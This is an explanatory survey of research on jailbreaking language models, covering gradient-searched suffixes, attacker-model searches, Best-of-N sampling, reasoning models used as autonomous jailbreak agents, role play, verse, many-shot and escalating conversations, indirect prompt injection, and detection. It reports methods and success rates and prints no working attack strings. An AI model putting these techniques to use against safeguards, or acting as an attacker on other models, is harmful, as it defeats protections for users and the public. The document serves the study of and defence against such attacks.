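Targeting the opening of a harmful answer is easier than targeting the whole answer, because a request has many possible answers and the attacker would have to write one in advance for each request. An opening is often enough because, as Qi and colleagues later found, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The target opening also restates the request. If it were only a word of agreement, the search could find a suffix that changed the subject and made the model agree to something harmless.

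The search is hard because text is discrete. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{89}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a token, but replacing one token with another is a large change, so the estimate may be wrong. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements at every position in the suffix. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process.

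Unlike GCG, the earlier method AutoPrompt chose one position in advance at each step and considered replacements only there. This difference mattered on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a well-defended model. Zou and colleagues used each method to tune one suffix on 25 requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. GCG's suffix worked on 84% of the new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. On Vicuna-7B, an easier target, both methods succeeded on 98% of requests.

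### Transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues then tested their suffixes on closed models, using 388 harmful requests. They had optimised the suffixes only on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models. The table gives the success rates. Its last column counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

| Model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
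| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM-2's figures are not directly comparable with the others because it had eight chances to produce a harmful reply to each prompt. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output. They also found that running the search for too long could make a suffix less effective on other models, because it overfitted to the models used in the search.

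Suffixes optimised on some models do not reliably work on others, although the earlier results gave many people the impression that one suffix could break almost any model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies above the rate for the plain request on 13 open models. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco had an average effect of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three for safety using human or model preferences between replies.

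Three suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Suffixes optimised on either the 7B or the 13B version of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the other. Models trained for safety only on example replies were much easier to break, even when they refused most harmful requests that had no suffix. A low rate of harmful replies in an ordinary safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an optimised suffix.

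Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Matching refusal phrases tends to inflate success rates, and Meade and colleagues used a guard classifier as the judge instead. They still reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from closed models because a developer may have patched a model against published suffixes without telling anyone.

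Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, nevertheless treat transfer as well established. The two papers are compatible if "transfer" means only that some suffixes work on other models, which is a much weaker claim than saying a typical suffix works on most models. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models, then looked for what distinguished the suffixes that worked on other requests.

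They used the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusal. For a request with activations $a$, and activations $a_s$ once the suffix is added, they defined the suffix's push away from the refusal direction $v$ as

$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a_s, v\rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how far the activations extend along $v$, so a large $\Delta$ means that the suffix has moved the request well away from refusal. Suffixes with a larger $\Delta$ tended to transfer better. Requests that had little activity along the refusal direction before the suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Surprisingly, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been optimised for but worked on others.

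Suffixes found by attacking Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to break, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. An attacker may therefore benefit from developing suffixes on a more resistant model, although results from one pair of small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces GCG's effect to information that flows from the suffix to the last few tokens before the reply begins. Suffixes that dominated this flow more worked on a wider range of requests. When the researchers suppressed this dominance, attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of the model's usefulness. This fits the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that a suffix drew attention away from the harmful instruction.

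Newer models may resist GCG better. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it directly on three open models, with GPT-4o judging the replies. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on larger models to their size, but the three models come from different developers and had different safety training. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so the reply opening that GCG usually targets may not suit it. The researchers kept the search small to save computing power, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

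A model may still be vulnerable to an adversarial suffix even if GCG fails to find one. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI coding agents with access to more than 30 published search methods wrote stronger methods for attacking open-weight models.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can use a second language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the reply and score to revise the prompt. The target sees each version without the earlier attempts. The paper's title refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates several rewrites of each promising prompt and drops the weak ones.

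The score has a similar role to GCG's loss but is much less informative. A gradient gives an estimate of the effect of every possible replacement in the suffix, while a refusal gives little indication of what to change. The attacker model compensates by using what it learned about language and persuasion in training. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so a filter for strange text is unlikely to catch them. The outcome still depends on how many searches run in parallel, as Nguyen and colleagues found with one rewriting attack.

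Random variation can find jailbreaks without an attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to each of 159 HarmBench requests, such as altering capital letters, and sent each version to the target model until one produced a harmful reply. They checked apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 41% for up to 100 variations and 78% for up to 10,000. On GPT-4o, the success rate reached 89%. They counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if the answer was incomplete, so some of these jailbreaks would be of limited use to an attacker.

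The success rate after $N$ tries followed a power law over much of the range they tested:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ vary from model to model. The left side is zero when the ASR is 100%, so the formula describes how quickly the ASR approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give $b \approx 0.28$, so multiplying the number of tries by ten divides $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ by about 1.9. By that rule, 1,000 tries would give an ASR of about 62%, and 100,000 would give about 88%.

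This growth is much slower than it would be if every request were equally easy to break. An attack that worked on 41% of requests within 100 tries would then work on more than 99% within 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* describes this pattern of slower growth for requests that differ in difficulty.

The power law lets defenders use a modest number of tries to estimate how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries on text to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. The curve suggests that any request would eventually succeed, but they did not test far enough to establish that.

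Some of Best-of-N's success comes from asking many times. To measure how much the variations add, Hughes and colleagues also sent the same requests 500 times unchanged. On the three text models they compared, the varied requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unchanged ones. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N therefore tends to find prompts that succeed partly by chance, whereas a good GCG suffix can work on many requests.

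Reinforcement learning can train an attacker model in advance. The attacker writes a prompt, receives a reward if the target produces the desired behaviour, and becomes more likely to write similar prompts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes "investigator agents" that Li and colleagues trained this way. Some had only about a billion parameters but could jailbreak much larger models. Many of their strategies were readable, such as repetition or asking the target to continue a text. Training may take very many queries, but the trained attacker may need only a few for each new request.

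### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether an off-the-shelf reasoning model could carry out an entire attack through conversation. The paper is the source of a widely quoted 97% success rate.

The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a harmful goal and instructions for pursuing it, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with small talk and escalate gradually. The experiment covered 70 goals in seven categories and produced 25,200 replies from the targets.

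Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. They were supposed to reserve a 5 for detailed instructions a layperson could follow. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores agreed closely with those of the three researchers. But the judges agreed only moderately with one another on exact scores, and nobody checked whether all the instructions were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were both judges and targets, so they sometimes scored their own replies.

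The 97.14% is the share of goals, 68 of 70, that received the top score at least once from any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. Each goal had 360 chances. The figure does not measure how often conversations succeeded or how often a typical model complied. Only 2.31% of replies in the drugs category received the top score, and even in cybercrime the share was 7.89%.

With that many chances, judging errors could matter. If the judges wrongly and independently gave a top score of 5 to 1% of harmless replies, about 97% of goals would get at least one by accident. The results for individual targets suggest that this is not the main explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet produced 2,800 replies, but they received a top score on only two of the 70 goals (2.86%). The share was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 34.29% for o4-mini. These are still the best results from four attackers, but they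 are a much better guide to an individual model than the headline number is.

The attackers also differed widely. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the goals, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%. Qwen often revealed its plan to the target, or dropped its role as attacker and began defending against the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop after getting a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more.

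Hagendorff and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what made the attack work. When they sent the 70 requests directly, the average harm score was below 0.5, and no target gave a reply with the highest harm score to more than 4.28% of them. The conversation helped, although each target also had more chances to fail in the main experiment. They also used DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker for ten of the goals, and only 4 of 900 replies received the highest harm score.

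The evidence is weak for their conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had an average harm score of 0.885 as an attacker, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. It was also the only non-reasoning attacker, and one model cannot represent all others of its kind. Reasoning may well help, but an attacker also has to stay on task and not refuse the task.

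The attackers were "autonomous" in that no person intervened during the conversations, but the researchers had written and tested detailed instructions that included suggested persuasive strategies. When they gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not appear to succeed. Most of the strategies it used in the main experiment, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, were in the instructions.

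The attack also largely failed against a simple defence. The researchers appended a fixed safety reminder to every message that reached the target and reran ten goals with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. Only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. However, the attacker had no instructions for dealing with the reminder, and the researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests.

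### Images and audio

Images and audio recordings give an optimiser an easier problem because it can change them by small amounts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If $x$ is the image and $\delta$ a small change to it, the loss changes approximately as

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ shows which way to move each number in the image to reduce the loss. If no number may move by more than $\epsilon$, the loss can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, to a first-order approximation. Each change can be too small to see, but the effects of 150,528 changes add up. The same reasoning applies to sound recordings, which are also long lists of numbers. GCG can change only a few tokens, and it has to replace each one outright instead of adjusting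 it slightly.

Zou and colleagues cite earlier work on models that read images, in which searching for an input that produced the desired first token of the reply was often enough. This approach depends on access to gradients, however. An attacker with only black-box access has to optimise the input on an open model and hope it also works on the target, or vary the input and watch the target's replies.

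Hughes and colleagues took the second approach. They wrote harmful requests as text in pictures and randomly varied features such as the font, colour and position. For spoken requests, they varied the speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 tries per request, the pictures succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 33% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recordings succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o's voice interface.

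With the same number of tries, text attacks worked on 87% of requests to GPT-4o, so these results do not show that models are more vulnerable to images than to text. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to audio than to text, but the researchers describe many failed attempts to find better audio attacks.

### What a detector can see

The table compares the main kinds of search. "Tries on the target" means prompts sent to the model under attack, excluding any search on the attacker's own computer.

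| Search | Access | Tries on the target | Appearance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights of the target or of a substitute | Few if the suffix transfers | Readable request followed by nonsense |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies only | Often tens | Fluent text |
| Best-of-N | Replies only | Up to thousands | Recognisable but distorted text, image or audio |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Replies only | Many in training, possibly few afterwards | Often readable text |
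| Reasoning model in conversation | Replies only | Ten per conversation in Hagendorff and colleagues' test | Fluent text that escalates gradually |
| Optimised image or audio | Weights of the target or of a substitute | Few if the attack transfers | Can look or sound almost normal |

A GCG suffix stands out because ordinary users rarely type strings of unrelated tokens. A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, can look for such strings, but it is much less useful against prompts written by a language model, which are usually fluent. A conversation that escalates gradually may contain no single message that looks harmful, so a detector may have to analyze several turns together.

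One distorted message from a Best-of-N search may look like bad typing, but thousands of versions of the same request from one account are unlikely to be innocent. If the attacker runs the search on an open model instead, the target model's provider doesn't receive those attempts, and its detectors can examine only the finished prompt.

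## Attacks written in ordinary language or hidden in documents

People write many jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, without using a search program, and a reader may notice nothing unusual except the tone or length. Some of these attacks reframe a harmful request so that it seems to come from a novelist or a researcher. Some put the request into a code, a rare language or verse. Others place a very long text before the request or spread the request over a conversation. Prompt injections also use ordinary language, but the attacker hides them in a document that the model reads for someone else.

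### Role play, persuasion and the Italian challenge

A framing attack leaves the harmful goal readable but changes the apparent reason for it. The user may ask the model to answer as a character without scruples, or present the request as part of a game. The user may also try to persuade the model by citing an expert's approval, an emergency or an earlier favour. These attacks create competing objectives, because developers train models to follow instructions and play along with fiction as well as to refuse harmful requests. Models have also learned patterns of social influence from the human conversations in their training text.

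False claims about the purpose of a request are hard to rule out because similar claims are often true. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that LayerX, a cybersecurity firm, could get Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. Professional testers make the same claim honestly, and a model that always refused them could not help them defend a network.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) recorded which attack techniques people choose on their own. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included drawing out gender or ethnic bias, obtaining harmful information, getting the model to make things up and extracting a secret word from the system prompt. The students wrote mostly in Italian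 and produced 1,364 dialogues, averaging about three attacking prompts each. The attacks succeeded in 185 dialogues (13.6%).

The researchers labelled the techniques by hand, using a taxonomy of seven families based on how each attack works. The table also includes two groups outside the taxonomy: triggers that earlier researchers had found by automated search, and plain requests.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
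|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Sets a role, a story or an innocent-looking context | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that clash with refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads or applies pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading context in the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
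| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority over the model | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made triggers | Reuses a string from an automated search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here refers to material that the user adds to the conversation, including gradual escalation, rather than to corrupted training data, the term's usual meaning.

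Every family did better than asking plainly, but their ranking is uncertain. The seven counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues, because most attacks mixed techniques. A weak technique could therefore seem effective because it was used with a strong one. The students also chose their own methods, and one task, getting the model to break arbitrary rules in its system prompt, had a success rate of 48%. Any technique used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

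Role play was the most common single technique, used in 331 dialogues. Prefix injection, which includes telling the model how to begin its reply, succeeded 31.1% of the time. That fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects a reply's first few words. The success rates are weak evidence of how larger commercial models would respond, because those models have had much more safety training than a small research model.

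### Ciphers, rare languages and verse

An attacker can also keep the framing of a request and change its form, for example by encoding it or translating it into a rare language. This exploits mismatched generalisation, but it can also make the answer worse, as happened with Base64 and Scots Gaelic. Poor decoding may also explain why encoding was the least successful of the seven families of attack against Minerva.

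Verse avoids this problem because the request stays in a language the model handles well, so verse is a good test of whether a change of style can defeat safety training. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 models from nine developers. The Indian Express reported that poetry tricked 31 systems, but that figure matches a later benchmark from the same group, which used other kinds of rewriting.

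The researchers first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each ending in a request for help with something dangerous. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. They then had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons into verse, using fixed instructions and five of the handmade poems as style examples. This larger set is the better experiment because each poem can be compared with its prose original. Each model received every prompt once. Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote, and five people checked 600 of them. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for seven of the models and for all 25.

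| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Verse raised the rate of unsafe replies by more than 18 percentage points on 18 of the 25 models. It had little effect on the GPT-5 and Claude models, so calling it "universal" is an overstatement. Not all of them resisted the handmade poems as well, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 9.7% of the automatic poems and to 9 of the 20 handmade ones. A skilled writer may produce more effective poems than automatic conversion does, but the handmade set was tiny and concentrated on different topics.

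The judging leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. A reply counted as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker. All three judge models were also among the models tested. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that their figures are a lower bound, yet they note that model judges tend to label too many replies unsafe, which would make the figures too high. But these problems affect both prose and verse, and are unlikely to explain a jump from 8.8% to 76.7%.

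A poem differs from its prose original in more than style, so style alone may not cause the jump. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B, an open model whose rate of unsafe replies rose from 10.4% for prose prompts to 46.9% for verse. In 30 pairs of prompts, they removed poetic devices from the poems or added them to the prose. Removing rhyme changed the result from an unsafe reply to a refusal for 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 refusals into unsafe replies, but in all seven cases this was because a milder word had replaced a blunt one to fit the rhyme.

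The researchers then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems, which changed the outcomes. Swapping in moderately neutral words did not. The results suggest that verse works partly by replacing the words that safety training taught the model to react to, but the sample was only thirty pairs on one model, and no single device was necessary or sufficient. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. Rewriting a request as a poem can defeat the safety training of many models, but these experiments do not show that style alone is responsible.

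More recent models still give unsafe replies far more often when harmful requests are reworded. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested 31 models on 7,047 items made by rewriting MLCommons prompts in five scholarly or literary styles. The models gave unsafe replies to 3.84% of the plain prompts and about 55% of the rewritten ones. Rates on the rewritten prompts ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, with 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests about weapons of mass destruction, the rate was zero for both Claude models and 24.4% for GPT-5.4.

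This benchmark is an even weaker test of style alone, because each rewritten prompt also gives the model an intellectual task, such as interpreting a text, whose solution contains the harmful answer. The attacks therefore combine competing objectives with an unfamiliar form. The three judges, again open-weight models, had instructions to label a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain, which probably raised the figures.

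Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.6% with verse and 25.5% with the later rewrites, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 8.9% to 55.6%. Differences in judging may explain part of the increase, but it seems that a model can resist one unfamiliar form without resisting the next.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability, called in-context learning. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end, and the model continues the pattern by answering it. The attack became practical when developers expanded the amount of text a model could read at once from the length of an essay to that of several novels.

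*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0's answers to violent, deceptive or otherwise harmful requests, while 256 worked consistently, according to a classifier that recognised refusals. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the wrong answers on a yes-or-no test of traits such as psychopathy. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because giving a bad one-word answer is much easier than writing correct instructions for something dangerous.

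The examples don't have to match the final question. When the target was deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker can therefore use the method without already having the kind of answer they want.

The attack grows stronger with the number of examples $n$ in a regular way:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

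The left side is zero when the harmful reply is certain and large when it is very unlikely. $C$ sets the starting point, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the model learns from the examples. If $K$ is zero, the relationship is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Invented numbers show why the attack can seem to start working suddenly. Let $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With one example, the left side is 8 and the probability of the harmful reply is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. With 16 examples, the left side falls to 2 and the probability rises to 14%. With 256 examples, the probability is 61%. A tester who stopped at two or three examples would think the model was safe, although the left side was already falling steadily. This is why Anil and colleagues measured probabilities as well as counting successes.

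A lasting defence would bring $\alpha$ close to zero, or raise $K$, which caps the probability at about $e^{-K}$ however long the prompt is. Ordinary safety training and training on examples of the attack itself both raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost the same. Multiplying $C$ by some factor multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs by that factor raised to the power $1/\alpha$. In the invented case, doubling $C$ to 16 raises the number needed to reach 61% from 256 to 1,024. This can be adequate protection if the model cannot read that much text, but if it can, the attacker only has to add more examples.

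Such a fix could also weaken in-context learning on harmless tasks, which follows the same kind of curve and may depend on the same mechanism. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model. Changing the prompt before the model reads it may be more promising than training. Anil and colleagues found that putting examples of refusals at the start lowered the success rate of a 205-example attack only from 61% to 54%, while adding warnings at both the start and the end lowered it to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that placing one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end greatly reduced attack success, both on open-weight models and on models reached through a paid service. Text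 near the end of a prompt may have more influence on the reply, but the studies also differed in other ways.

### Conversations that escalate

In a Crescendo attack, the user starts with a general question about a topic and asks for slightly more in each message, often by referring to the model's previous reply. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named the method in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They suggest that it works because models follow patterns and attend closely to recent text, especially their own. By the time the user asks for something prohibited, the conversation already contains a lot of closely related material.

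Russinovich and colleagues tried the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven systems, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. They judged the results themselves and counted a success in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the 69, both on Gemini Pro, the model wrote the text but the product's filter caught it. They allowed up to four attempts per task, and in most attempts they reworded and resent any message that the model refused. Some of the tasks were mild, such as a rant full of swearing. The result shows that a patient person could nearly always succeed with these 2024 models, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed in a typical conversation.

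The attack exposed a weakness in defences that researchers had tested only on single prompts. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested an automated version of the attack, Crescendo, against a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. Automated Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with an average of 3.8% for a range of single-prompt attacks on the same defence in an earlier study. The two figures come from different requests and judges, and the model that judged the Crescendo attacks sometimes counted failures as successes, so the researchers repeated five of the attacks by hand to confirm that the weakness was real.

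More recent models vary as much in their resistance to conversational attacks as in their resistance to attacks written in verse. In the test by Hagendorff and colleagues, conversational attacks achieved most of their goals against DeepSeek-V3 but very few against Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Instructions hidden in pages and files

Unlike the attacks described so far, an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party rather than the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the method in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and used it successfully against several systems, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account and may never learn who the victim is.

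The attack is possible because a model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's question and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also input, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently only through training. Nothing in the design prevents the model from following a sentence in the page as an instruction.

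Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models do not separate the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be, and advised organisations to limit the damage an injection can do.

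Telling a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't fully solve the problem. A recipe is a list of instructions, and a user may reasonably ask an assistant to carry out the steps in a file. Whether the model should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the model may not be able to tell either from the wording.

The harm also depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write text, an injection can distort a summary. In early 2025, for example, researchers found hidden instructions in academic papers meant to draw favourable reviews from AI systems. An assistant that can send messages or open files can give away private information. The injected instruction may be an ordinary request, such as to forward a document, that would be harmless if the user had written it. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics is therefore unlikely to flag it.

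An injection can also take effect long after the model has read it. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions in a document could alter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, but only after the user later sent a suitable message. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's involvement and Gemini notifies users of changes to its memory.

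### Why one message may not be enough

Most of these attacks are hard to detect by reading one message at a time. A Crescendo attack may open with a question that a history student would ask, and most people who ask a model to play a villain want a story. Many-shot jailbreaking is an exception, because hundreds of mock exchanges in one prompt are easy to spot.

An unusual style is also easy to recognise, but recognising it is of limited use for detecting attacks. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the attention patterns inside Qwen3-14B as it processed harmful prompts. The classifiers could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but they were much worse at predicting which prompts of the same form would get an unsafe reply. A detector that flagged every poem would catch this attack, but it would also flag harmless poems.

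Reading several messages together helps detect attacks, though perhaps not enough. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attack dialogues from the Italian challenge and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. They left out attacks on the system prompt, where intent was harder to judge. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it in its instructions. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in two, and GPT-5 missed 18 attacks both times.

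The gain is probably real, but it may not mean that GPT-5 became a better detector. The test contained no harmless conversations, so it could not measure false positives, and a system that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The long list of attack techniques could have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy on the same challenge, which may have given it an advantage. In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in use, and its average recall across the seven families rose only from 0.22 to 0.26.

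A detector can also read the model's replies, where the harmful material must eventually appear. Gemini's filter stopped two of the Crescendo attacks this way. An attacker can respond by collecting the answer across separate conversations, in pieces that look harmless on their own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, finds that most research still examines one conversation at a time. Those results may not carry over to attacks that can be detected only by linking several conversations.

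## Attacks that draw out biased output

Most of the attacks described so far are meant to extract information that a model should withhold. The same methods can make a model insult a social group or treat its members worse than other people. Such failures are harder to define than help with making a weapon, and some cannot be detected from any single reply.

### Open bias and unequal treatment

Biased output takes two forms. One is text that openly demeans a group or repeats a stereotype about it, which a reader can recognise in a single reply. The other is unequal treatment, as when a model recommends a loan for one applicant but not for another who differs only in religion. Each reply may look reasonable on its own, so a reader can detect the bias only by comparing them.

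Open bias is not always obvious. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* that a stereotype can sound neutral or even kind. Even a factually accurate stereotype can do harm when repeated, because repeating it reinforces an existing hierarchy.

Researchers look for unequal treatment using counterfactual pairs, two prompts that differ only in the social group they mention. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sets of more than two prompts and requires that the group be irrelevant to the request. For example, it excludes a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent, because the best answer may depend on who is asking.

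A difference between two replies does not prove that the group caused it. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, so *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the group reverses 12% of a model's decisions and paraphrasing reverses 11%, most of the 12% is ordinary instability.

People also disagree about which differences count. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared replies to paired questions about care for seriously ill patients and judged that 91% of the replies should not have differed between the two patients. The measured rate of bias was 15% when a majority of graders had to agree, 26% when the researchers pooled the votes, and 57% when one grader's vote was enough. Researchers who report a bias rate therefore need to state who or what judged it, just as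 they should for an attack success rate.

### Bias that an attack reveals and bias that it instructs

An attack can reveal a bias that the model already has, or it can instruct the model to be biased. A persona prompt can do either. For example, a user might tell a model to play a landlord who despises northerners and then ask what the landlord thinks of a northern applicant. A contemptuous reply shows that the model will write contempt on request, but it is little evidence of the model's own tendencies, since the user chose both the target and the attitude.

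Suppose the persona is simply a busy landlord, and the user submits the same application twice, once from a northerner and once from a southerner. If the landlord accepts only the southerner, and does so more consistently than rewording alone would explain, the difference came from the model. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that personas can expose biases in this way.

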